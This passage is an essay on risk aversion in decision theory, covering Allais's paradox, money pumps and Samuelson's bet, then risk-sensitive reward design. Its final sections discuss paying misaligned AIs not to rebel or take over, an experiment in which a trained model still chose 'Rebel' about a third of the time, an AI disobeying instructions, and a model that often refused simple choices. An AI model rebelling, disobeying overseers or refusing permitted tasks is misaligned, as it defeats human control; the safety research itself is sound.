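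Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the person gives to their perception. Their best estimate of an amount is then a constant times e^(β × perceived logarithm). They take a chance p of X dollars over a sure C if p times their estimate of X is larger than their estimate of C. The constant cancels, and the errors are zero on average, so the person is equally likely to choose either option when

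p · X^β = C^β, or C = p^(1/β) · X.

If perception were perfect, β would be 1 and C would equal the expected value. With β = 0.8, the person underestimates how much larger the bigger prize is, so they choose a coin toss over a sure $10 more than half the time only if the toss could pay more than about $23.78. The required ratio is the same for a sure $1,000, so their caution doesn't vanish when the stakes are small. Their caution also doesn't depend on their wealth, because they judge only the prizes.

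Khaw, Li and Woodford need only claim that people have an imprecise sense of how much a printed number stands for, even when they read the digits correctly. However, their basic model doesn't explain the common-ratio pattern, because cutting both probabilities to a quarter multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number, so the model's prediction stays the same.

### Choices people take back

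Some choices may be mistakes by the standards of the people who make them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants, with real money at stake, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included the independence axiom and transitivity. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was.

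Many participants wanted to follow the axioms, and many changed their choices to fit them. The original choices of those who changed are poor evidence of a settled attitude to risk. Some may have revised their choices only because the experimenters pointed out an inconsistency, or because a rule sounds more convincing in the abstract than in a particular case. But they could also have removed the inconsistency by dropping the rule. Participants who kept their choices after seeing the conflict are more likely to have an attitude that the independence axiom excludes.

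### What can we infer from caution?

With β = ½, the person with noisy perception values a chance p of x dollars at p²x, as the rank-weighting agent and the penniless square-root agent do. But this person shares neither agent's reason for caution, because they value every dollar equally and would choose by expected value if they could perceive the amounts precisely.

This possibility weakens the case for a separate attitude to risk and the case for a concave utility function equally, since some of the behaviour that supports them may come from imprecision or confusion. An economist who fits a curve to these choices could choose √x and wrongly conclude that the person's tenth dollar is worth less to them than their first.

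Ratings of sure amounts still provide some evidence that money has diminishing value, because they don't involve risk. The careful participants in Bernheim and colleagues' experiments often refused to gamble for $30. Diminishing value can hardly explain how often they refused, so their choices are some evidence that caution also has another source. To show that this source is an attitude to risk, we would also need to know whether they would choose the same way after working out the expected values and considering the axioms.

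## Is it irrational to have an attitude to risk beyond utility?

Some people keep choosing A and D in Allais's problem even after learning that these choices break the independence axiom. They may have an attitude to risk that no utility function captures, but acting on it could still be a mistake. Critics argue that such choices depend on outcomes that should be irrelevant, that people who make them can't carry out their own plans, and that this kind of caution makes little sense over a lifetime of risks.

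### The sure-thing argument

In Allais's problem, the choice between A and B matters only if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn. A then pays $1 million for sure, and B gives a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The same is true of the choice between C and D, with C matching A and D matching B. The two choices differ only in tickets 12 to 100, which pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the agent takes.

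Someone who chooses A and D therefore breaks the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some event, changing that shared outcome shouldn't change which option an agent prefers. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, calls it the cornerstone of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In that theory, agents have degrees of belief about events instead of known probabilities, and the sure-thing principle plays the role of the independence axiom.

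The argument for the principle is that only one ticket will be drawn. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right shoe, because they can wear both. But nobody can collect the prizes on both ticket 1 and ticket 50, so it is hard to see how one prize could affect what the other is worth.

Buchak can accept that the prizes don't affect each other's worth. On her view, people choose an option as a means to their ends, and they have to choose before they know which ticket will come up. The million on tickets 12 to 100 matters because it makes option A a guarantee, whereas C can't guarantee anything. Buchak thinks people can rationally differ in how much weight they give a guarantee, just as they can in what they want.

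The sure-thing principle can't settle the dispute by itself, because it rules out the consideration that Buchak thinks an agent may weigh. A defender of the principle could redescribe the outcomes to include disappointment, but that doesn't work for people who wouldn't be disappointed. Buchak's critics need to show that people who violate the principle do badly by their own standards.

### Planning one thing and doing another

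The economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson have both defended the independence axiom with examples of choices made in stages. Consider the rank-weighting agent and the version of Allais's problem with a top prize of $2.5 million, in which it chooses A and D. Suppose it first learns whether its ticket is one of the first eleven, and chooses only if it is:

- Tickets 12–100 (89%): the agent gets $1 million.
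- Tickets 1–11 (11%): the agent chooses between
  - $1 million for sure, and
  - a gamble that pays $2.5 million on tickets 2–11 and nothing on ticket 1.

Before the draw, the agent values the plan to take the sure million (option A) at $1 million and the plan to gamble (option B) at $995,100, so it plans to take the sure million. But it already knows that if it learns its ticket is one of the first eleven, it will value the gamble at (10/11)² × $2.5 million, or about $2.07 million, and will prefer to gamble.

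Every agent with Allais's preferences has this problem if it considers only what can still happen. Suppose tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, so the tree contains C and D instead of A and B. The agent now plans to gamble. But once it knows that its ticket is one of the first eleven, it faces the same choice in both trees and must choose the same way in both, so it will depart from its plan in one of them.

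A trader can exploit this. Suppose the rank-weighting agent holds option B, and before the draw the trader offers to swap it for A for a $4,000 fee. The agent accepts, because A is worth $4,900 more to it. If its ticket is one of the first eleven, the trader offers to swap A back for B for another $4,000, and the agent accepts again. Whichever ticket comes up, the agent ends up with what B would have paid, minus $4,000 or $8,000. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

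### Two ways to avoid the pump

An agent could avoid the pump by predicting its own later choices. Thoma (2019) describes this strategy, sophisticated choice, in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the last choice and treats what it will do later as a fact about the world. It realises that it would exchange A for the gamble, so it doesn't pay for A.

However, the agent will pay up to $4,900 for a contract that removes its later choice. If it pays $4,000, it gets $996,000 for certain, although it could have had $1 million for certain by choosing the sure million later. It would also pay someone not to tell it, before it chooses, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. An expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information that it could use in its own choices.

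R. A. Briggs argues that this makes the sophisticated agent irrational, while Buchak argues that it needn't. Sensible people sometimes restrict their own choices, for example by handing over their car keys before drinking. But they are protecting themselves against bad judgement, whereas the rank-weighting agent is protecting itself against a choice that its own theory recommends.

The alternative is resolute choice. A resolute agent selects the best plan at the start and carries it out. It takes the sure million if its ticket is one of the first eleven, so it avoids the pump without paying for a contract. Edward McClennen, Machina and, to some extent, Buchak have defended this strategy. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes act against its current preferences. When it takes the million, it gives up a gamble that now seems worth twice as much, only because that was its plan.

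Thoma argues that this can still be rational on Buchak's view. If an agent's utility function alone describes its ends, its preference for the gamble is only a preference about how to pursue them. The agent can override that preference without acting against anything it ultimately wants. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the risk function less important, because the agent no longer uses that function to guide each choice as it arises.

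### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes offering some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The average gain from a hundred bets is $5,000, and Stefánsson notes that the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300.

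People may reason the same way about ordinary purchases. Stefánsson suggests that someone might buy a warranty for one laptop but not for each of a hundred, because skipping the warranties would almost certainly save more than the failures would cost.

The rank-weighting agent also refuses one bet and accepts a hundred. It values one bet at −100 + ¼ × 300 = −$25. For several bets taken together, its risk premium is half the expected difference between two independent draws of the total payoff.

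| Number of bets | Expected gain | Risk premium | Value to the rank-weighting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $75 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | $112.50 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | $140.63 | $9.38 |
| 10 | $500 | about $264 | about $236 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $850 | about $4,150 |

The last row uses the normal approximation. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but for a long series the premium grows only with the square root of that number. A hundred bets have a hundred times the expected gain of one bet but only ten times the spread.

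Samuelson's colleague claimed to be an expected utility maximiser, and Samuelson proved that such an agent can't choose this way if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series. Let B be the result of one bet. At each such level of wealth x, refusing the bet means that

E[u(x + B)] < u(x).

After 99 bets, the agent's wealth is a random amount X. Since the inequality holds for every value X can take, it also holds on average:

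E[u(X + B)] < E[u(X)].

A hundred bets are therefore worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

For example, an agent with an exponential utility function and α = 0.005 finds one bet as bad as losing $1.65 for certain, whatever its wealth. It finds a hundred bets exactly a hundred times as bad, so it would pay about $165 to avoid a series that will almost certainly make it thousands of dollars richer. The theorem doesn't cover the rank-weighting agent because the averaging step doesn't apply to it. This agent dislikes the extra bet when its wealth is certain, but the earlier bets act as background risk, which makes it less cautious about one more.

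Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurance company that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, but if it also brings in more owners, each owner's share becomes safer. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets that each risked $1 to win $2, since an expected utility maximiser with a smooth utility function is almost neutral towards such small risks.

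### Does caution disappear over a lifetime?

Thoma uses Samuelson's example to argue against Buchak's theory. People are rarely offered a hundred bets at once, but they face similar risks throughout their lives. Someone may have to choose every morning between cycling to work, which always takes the same time, and taking a train that might be early or late. If they are resolute and consider all these mornings together, they should choose the option with the best average result, even if they would be cautious about a single journey.

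The argument works only if the agent has a reason to consider the choices together. Thoma's reason is that a rational agent should try to choose as it would if it took everything relevant into account, a view that the philosopher James Joyce defends and many decision theorists share. Later risks are relevant to a resolute rank-weighting agent because they change what the present bet is worth. Thoma concludes that Buchak's theory implies roughly the same choices about small risks as expected utility theory. If each extra dollar has the same value to the agent, this means choosing by expected monetary value.

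In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) find an even more awkward result for Buchak's theory. On one natural way of fitting Allais's options into the rest of an agent's life, the model in her book is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse.

If Buchak lets agents consider each risk by itself, the same agent will value Samuelson's bet at −$25 when considering it alone, but at about $41.50 per bet when considering a hundred together. Thoma objects that the risk function would then no longer describe a stable way of dealing with risk, because the agent's valuations would depend so much on how it happened to group its choices.

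Sophisticated choice avoids Thoma's conclusion, but the agent misses a series of bets that it would gladly have accepted at the start. If it will face Samuelson's bet on each of a hundred days and no other risks, it will refuse on the last day. Knowing this, it refuses on the day before, and so on back to the first. It follows its preferences every day, yet it would pay up to about $4,150 to bind itself to accept every bet. Stefánsson has elsewhere called this kind of predicament the tragedy of the risk averse. Thoma adds that even a sophisticated agent may accept the bets if it never knows which will be the last, because it then has no known last bet from which to reason backward.

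### Where caution survives

Michael Zhao uses a long-run argument to reach the conclusion in his title, *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments have many exceptions. He also shows that these arguments count against some concave utility functions as well as risk functions.

In his example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The gamble cures slightly more people on average. The table covers different donors, all of whom would choose the sure cure if they faced the choice only once. It shows roughly how many times each would have to face the choice before they preferred to take the gamble every time.

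| Donor's attitude | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| u = square root of the number cured | 2,500 |
| u = logarithm of 1 plus the number cured | 5,000 |
| Rank-weighting, r(p) = p² | 320,000 |
| Exponential utility | no number is enough |

Wilkinson calculates the figures for the square root and the logarithm. The rank-weighting donor needs far more choices because each long shot has an expected advantage of only a hundredth of a person, while the risk premium for n long shots is about 5.7 × √n people. The total advantage exceeds the premium only when √n is above about 567. If the long shot cured 100 people instead of 101, its expected value would equal that of the sure cure, and none of these donors would ever prefer it.

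With money, where bets can also lead to losses, common utility functions can have the opposite effect. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considers agents that become less cautious as they get richer. One with a constant relative risk aversion of 2 needs wealth of at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, but at least $1,103 to accept eleven together, because eleven losses would leave it with almost nothing. According to Whelan, the economist Stephen Ross showed that an agent can refuse one bet but accept a long enough series only if there is a limit to how much utility it can lose but none to how much it can gain. The square root and the logarithm meet this condition in the donor's case, where the worst result is that nobody is cured, but the exponential function doesn't, because it has an upper limit.

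High stakes are another exception. Suppose the rank-weighting agent expects to take a hundred of Samuelson's bets and is now offered an even chance of winning $2 million or losing $1 million. The small bets barely affect this choice, and the agent still values the large gamble at about −$250,000. Wilkinson gives the example of a political leader deciding whether to start a war, and argues that a theory of choice matters most in such cases. A sophisticated agent also becomes cautious again near the end of its life, when few other risks remain.

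These exceptions are compatible with much of what Thoma says, since her argument is about caution over small risks. Wilkinson goes further and suggests that people who are still mildly cautious in each of many repeated choices may have stronger attitudes to risk than we thought. This might explain the donor's caution, but it doesn't explain why people refuse Samuelson's bet. An agent with r(p) = pᵏ values a lottery at the expected value of the worst of k draws. To refuse a hundred of Samuelson's bets, it would need a k of more than 1,000, and it would then also refuse to risk a single dollar on a coin toss for any prize anyone could offer.

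### Which premise should go?

Some people have concluded from Samuelson's theorem that it is irrational to refuse the single bet, because accepting the hundred is obviously sensible. Stefánsson examines the strongest version of this argument that he can find. It has three premises:

- The agent prefers to refuse one more bet at every level of wealth that the earlier bets could produce.
- Event-wise dominance: if, for every event in some division of the possibilities, an agent finds one option at least as good as another given that event, and strictly better given at least one of them, it should prefer that option overall.
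- Transitivity.

The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever the results of the first 99 bets, the agent prefers not to add another. By event-wise dominance, it should therefore prefer 99 bets to 100. The same step applies to each earlier bet, so by transitivity it should prefer no bets to 100.

Almost everyone accepts state-wise dominance, a weaker principle that resembles event-wise dominance. It applies only if one option is at least as good in every state, where a state settles every detail of what happens. It isn't enough for the proof, because the hundredth bet makes the agent richer in every state where it wins. An event such as "the first 99 bets gained $3,900" leaves the result of the hundredth bet open.

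Stefánsson gives an example of how a cautious person might reasonably violate event-wise dominance. In a draw from a hundred tickets, one option pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. Another pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34 but nothing on ticket 1. Neither pays anything on the other tickets. If the person knew that one of the first 34 tickets would come up, they might take the $2,400 to be sure of winning. Yet before the draw, they might prefer the chance of $3,500, since they may well get nothing anyway. The higher payment on tickets 2 to 34 gives them a reason for this preference. Stefánsson asks why a division into two large groups of tickets should count for more than a division into single tickets.

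Stefánsson also shows that event-wise dominance implies the sure-thing principle if the agent can compare any two options given any event. Anyone who thinks a separate attitude to risk can be rational already rejects that principle. He therefore concludes that the argument begs the question against them and doesn't show that moderate risk aversion is irrational.

Expected utility theorists accept event-wise dominance and transitivity. If they also think any sensible person would accept the hundred bets, they must give up the first premise and say that a rational agent would accept the single bet at some of the levels of wealth the agent might reach. Otherwise, they must defend the exponential agent, which refuses even the hundred. Those who want to refuse one bet at every level of wealth but accept a hundred must reject either event-wise dominance or transitivity. Stefánsson acknowledges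 that they must also justify considering the single bet in isolation, and leaves open whether they can.

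## What changes when an artificial agent is given one kind of risk aversion or the other?

The designer of an artificial agent must specify what it should pursue, and can choose where its caution comes from. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the designer writes a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state of the environment. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

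Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected return, so it is risk-neutral about return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a choice between a reliable 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. The standard agent gambles because the gamble's expected return is 5.5, although many designers would prefer the reliable 5.

### Three places to put the caution

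A designer who wants the agent to take the 5 could apply a curved utility function to each reward, apply one to the return, or change how the agent weights the possible returns. For simplicity, the examples have no discounting unless stated otherwise.

The easiest method is to curve each reward. If the designer replaces every reward with its square root, the agent takes the 5, but it also prefers rewards of 5 and 5 to rewards of 10 and 0, because √5 + √5 is about 4.47 and √10 + √0 is about 3.16. Both pairs total 10 and neither involves chance, so the agent simply prefers steady rewards, like someone who wants steady consumption. This doesn't make it averse to risk in the total. It is indifferent between a coin that gives it either 4 and 4 or 1 and 1 and a coin that gives it either 4 and 1 or 1 and 4, although only the first coin makes the total risky. Its choices also depend on how the designer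 divides up the reward, since a reward of 10 at the end of a job adds 3.16, while ten rewards of 1 along the way add 10.

Curving the return avoids these problems, since only the total matters. The agent then behaves like the square-root agent, with the return in place of wealth. With nothing banked, it takes the sure 5, because √5 ≈ 2.236 is more than ½√11 ≈ 1.658. With 100 already banked, it gambles, because ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.268 is more than √105 ≈ 10.247. It switches to gambling once it has banked more than 10.125. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this unless the state records past rewards.

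The designer could instead leave the returns unchanged and apply a risk function to their probabilities, as the rank-weighting agent does. Engineers often use a tail measure, which considers only the worst part of the distribution. One such measure, the average of the worst half of returns, has a risk function that is zero up to a probability of ½ and then rises in a straight line to 1.

| What the agent maximises | 5 and 5, or 10 and 0 | 5, or an even chance of 11 or 0 | The same with 100 banked |
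|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | indifferent | gambles | gambles |
| Expected sum of the square roots of rewards | 5 and 5 | takes 5 | takes 5 |
| Expected square root of the return | indifferent | takes 5 | gambles |
| Expected exponential utility of the return (α = 0.1) | indifferent | takes 5 | takes 5 |
| Return weighted by r(p) = p² | indifferent | takes 5 | takes 5 |
| Average of the worst half of returns | indifferent | takes 5 | takes 5 |

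### Why a new reward function isn't enough

One might hope to find some cleverer reward function whose ordinary return equals the square root of the original return. Skalse and Abate proved that this is impossible under fairly general conditions. They consider endless sequences of states and actions, and two reward functions with the same discount factor of at least 0.5. If both rank every sequence in the same order by return, then

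G₁ = b · G₂ + a, with b > 0,

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. The new return can therefore differ from the old one only in its zero and its unit. Unless the original return is the same for every sequence, no reward function over states and actions can produce its square root, its logarithm or its exponential utility.

An example with a discount factor of ½ shows why. A reward of 10 followed by zeros for ever has a return of 10. A reward of 5 at every step also has a return of 10, because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10. Let R be the new reward function. It must rank these sequences equally too, and its return for endless zeros after the first step is R(0), so

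R(10) + R(0) = 2 · R(5).

The new value of 5 is therefore halfway between the new values of 0 and 10, which rules out a curve. The same argument works for any three rewards. If the discount factor is at least ½, some sequence of the lowest and highest rewards has the same return as repeating the middle one, so the middle reward must keep its relative position between them. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem fails for lower discount factors, but designers rarely use them and typically choose 0.9 or more.

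The theorem requires the two returns to agree on every sequence, including those that the environment makes impossible. Suppose that the environment branches like a tree, so that each state can be reached in only one way, and rewards stop at the end of each branch. Each state then determines what the agent has earned so far, and a new reward function can produce any transformation of the return. But the designer has to know the environment in detail to write this function, and it may produce different behaviour in other environments.

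A designer may care only about which policy is best. For any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some reward function makes that policy optimal, but this helps little if the designer doesn't yet know which policy to aim for. Skalse and Abate add that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward function should also rank the other policies correctly.

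The most direct solution is to include the total reward so far in the state. The designer can then reward each step with the increase in the square root of that total. Rewards of 5 and 5 become 2.24 and 0.93, while 10 and 0 become 3.16 and 0, so both sequences add up to 3.16, the square root of 10. With discounting, the state must also include the number of steps that have passed. Alternatively, the designer can keep the original rewards and use a learning algorithm made for risk-sensitive objectives.

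### The special place of exponential utility

An agent with exponential utility doesn't need to remember its past rewards, because they never change its choices. With α = 0.1, it values the even chance of 11 or 0 at about 4.06, so it takes the sure 5 however much it has already earned.

Skalse and Abate's theorem still applies, because the exponential terms for successive rewards multiply instead of adding up. But the designer can change the way the agent calculates values. Working backwards from the end of the episode, the agent gives each state the value

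V = −(1/α) · ln E[e^(−α(reward + V′))],

where V′ is the value of the next state. This is the certainty equivalent of everything still to come. With discounting, the agent needs a clock as well, because later gambles count as smaller. If γ is 0.9, a gamble ten steps into the episode counts at about a third of its size, and the agent is less cautious about it.

### Tail measures and broken plans

An agent that maximises the average of its worst half of returns can also ignore a sure amount it has already banked, but it may not carry out its own plans. Suppose a fair coin gives it 100 on tails, and on heads lets it choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. Before the toss, it plans to take the gamble if the coin lands heads, because heads makes up the worst half of its returns and the gamble averages 5.5 there. After the coin lands heads, the worst half of the gamble is 0, so the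 agent takes the sure 5 instead.

Before the toss, the worst half of the agent's returns are those that follow heads. That half averages 5 if the agent takes the 5 and 5.5 if it gambles, so it plans to gamble. Once the coin has landed heads, the worst half of the gamble is the 0, which is less than 5, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 5. The rank-weighting agent also abandoned its plan when it faced Allais's choice in stages.

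A designer can make the agent stick to its plan by giving it a fixed target. The average of the worst half equals the highest value, over all targets c, of

c − 2 × (the average shortfall of the return below c).

In the example, 50 is one of the best targets for both plans. If the agent keeps that target after heads and minimises its expected shortfall below it, it gambles as planned. But with a fixed target, this is the same as maximising expected utility, where utility is a concave function of the return with slope 2 below the target and 0 above it. The agent therefore once again has to remember the return it has already received. The separate attitude to risk now affects only the agent's initial choice of target.

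Another solution is to apply the tail measure at every step, working backwards, as with recursive preferences. This makes the agent consistent but can make it extremely cautious. Suppose it faces ten coin tosses, each for 10 or nothing. The total averages 50, and the worst half of outcomes averages about 37.7. If the agent applies the measure one toss at a time, it values each toss, and therefore the whole series, at zero.

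### Paying an AI not to rebel

The designs so far concern an agent's attitude to the reward its designer specified. But an AI system might learn goals that its developers didn't intend, and its attitude to risk would then affect how dangerous it is. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should consider training AIs to be risk averse in resources such as money and computing power, as an extra safeguard. Developers could still pay a risk-averse AI with the wrong goals to cooperate, and it would then have something to lose by rebelling.

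They recommend constant absolute risk aversion over the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay. Their main example uses

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

with w in dollars. The AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it a vast fortune and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It thinks that, if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the promised x dollars. The utility of the fortune is practically 1, so the AI cooperates if

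0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50.

This holds when x is at least $394. If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill would pay much more, to allow for errors and because the AI might deserve it.

The table compares this agent with others that start with nothing. It lists the smallest payment that gets each agent to cooperate when the chance of being paid is one percentage point higher than the chance of a successful rebellion.

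| Agent | Payment 51% likely, success 50% | Payment 61% likely, success 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 98% of the fortune | 98% of the fortune |
| Square-root agent | 96% of the fortune | 97% of the fortune |
| Rank-weighting agent | 96% of the fortune | 97% of the fortune |
| Average of the worst half | any payment | 91% of the fortune |
| Exponential utility, α = 0.01 | $394 | $412 |

The square-root agent has a curved utility function and the rank-weighting agent has a separate attitude to risk, but both are almost as expensive as the risk-neutral agent. The exponential agent is cheap because its utility has an upper limit. This is one of Thornley and MacAskill's reasons for choosing exponential utility over rank-dependent utility. However, utility with constant relative risk aversion also has an upper limit when the coefficient is above 1, so they need other reasons to reject it.

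An agent with exponential utility doesn't become bolder as it grows richer. Its choices don't depend on independent background risks either, so trainers can tell whether it chose correctly without knowing what it owns or expects to earn. An AI also seems unlikely to reason its way out of this attitude. Unlike a rank-dependent agent, it obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and is safe from the usual money pumps, and long-run arguments don't change its choices. Refusing even a hundred favourable bets looks like a defect in a person, but it is useful in an AI that might otherwise gamble.

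Thornley and MacAskill describe their proposal as giving resources diminishing marginal utility, but they mean this only as a claim about gambles. They say a rich AI need not work less hard for another dollar, and they suggest training AIs to work equally hard whatever they own. If we measure the value of money by effort, such an AI would have a straight f and an exponential g in Alaoui and Penta's terms, so all its caution would come from its attitude to risk rather than from money losing its value.

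They also propose a way to build this attitude into ordinary training. The trainer pays the AI real money at each step, in amounts that make the AI's utility rise in proportion to its reward. If each unit of reward should add 0.1 to utility, an AI that starts with no money earns $10.54 for the first unit, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth. The payments have to depend on what the AI has already earned, much as the square-root design needed a record of past rewards. A policy with a higher expected return then also has a higher expected utility of money. But an AI that cares only about reward and ignores the money would behave the same way during training, so good results wouldn't show that the AI had learned the intended attitude.

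### Objections to the proposal

The scheme works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An extremely powerful AI might be almost certain that it could take over, in which case no payment would be enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but argue that developers could make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which might reveal their real goals or help with safety research. Critics reply that the scheme may only delay a rebellion until it is more likely to succeed.

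Exponential utility also has no lower limit. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 counts each blue paperclip as a dollar gained and each red one as a dollar lost. It would give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, because getting 2,000 red ones has a utility of about −485 million. An AI with this attitude to human welfare might disobey instructions that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise developers not to combine this attitude with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. Paying the AI reduces the problem, since it could use the money to make a catastrophe less bad, but they don't claim that payment eliminates the problem.

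Some critics also worry that outsiders could bribe an AI that is so easily satisfied. Thornley and MacAskill answer that an offer's credibility matters more to such an AI than its size. If the AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to keep their word and an outsider is 50% likely to, it will prefer the developers' $394 to any amount the outsider offers. This is a good answer as long as the AI trusts the developers more. If it doesn't, the same caution prevents them from winning it back with a larger offer.

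Making an AI more risk-averse doesn't always make it safer. An AI with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of a $394 payment to stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success. A more risk-averse AI, with α = 0.1, would steal the $10.

### Does caution learned on small gambles carry over to large ones?

Developers can't safely let an AI practise on real chances to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones. Thornley and five other researchers tested this in 2026 with Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba. They trained it on written choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on choices between a safer option called "Cooperate" and a riskier one called "Rebel", with prizes far larger than the world economy.

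| Training | Share of choices for "Cooperate" at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Examples of risk-averse answers | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |

Much of the caution carried over, but even the best version chose to rebel almost a third of the time. The researchers call the results encouraging but insufficient, and they found similar results with several other models. The prizes were only words in a prompt, so the experiment can't show how a model would act if it believed it could take over.

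The training also made the models somewhat more cautious about computing time and lives saved. If they had learned only that extra dollars matter less, they would have had no reason to become more cautious about lives, so they may have learned a more general attitude to risk. But they may only have learned a way of handling numbers and applied it to whatever the numbers counted.

### What do measurements of language models show?

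*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the certainty equivalents of language models that had no special training in risk aversion. In one test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The paper treats 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, presumably because the sure amounts were whole numbers and a neutral model switches at about 10.

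Most of the newer models tested were close to risk-neutral, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Opus 5's answers also depended more on the wording and layout of the question. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or one at a time, while the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't change.

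Mikaelson and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate a model's attitude to risk from the marginal utility of the prizes. If a model had valued the gamble at 5 tokens, it could have been reasoning like either the square-root agent or the rank-weighting agent. Adding 1,000 tokens to every outcome would help distinguish the two, because the rank-weighting agent's risk premium would stay at 5 tokens while the square-root agent's would fall to about 0.025. Mikaelson and colleagues also used only even chances, which reveal little about how a model weights small probabilities.

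The neutral results are easier to interpret. A model could combine diminishing value with a liking for risk that exactly cancels it, but this seems unlikely across many kinds of prize. Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are consistent because they more often calculate expected values and choose the larger one. If so, the tests may show how models solve a numerical problem rather than how they would act without stated odds.

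Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, used less artificial tasks and separated a model's attitude to risk from its beliefs about it. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing money. Each model first stated how risky the situation was and then chose how boldly to act. The order of the models from most cautious to boldest was the same in all three tasks, except that Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. There were only six models, so with Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task did not correlate significantly with the order in either of the others.

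This method can distinguish a model that underestimates a danger from one that estimates it correctly and still takes the risk, but it can't show why a model is cautious. A model that treats a patient as urgent may rate missing an emergency as far worse than wasting a doctor's time, or it may give extra weight to the worst outcome regardless of how much worse it is than the others. To tell which, researchers would have to measure how badly the model rates each outcome without using risky choices, as economists have tried to do with people.
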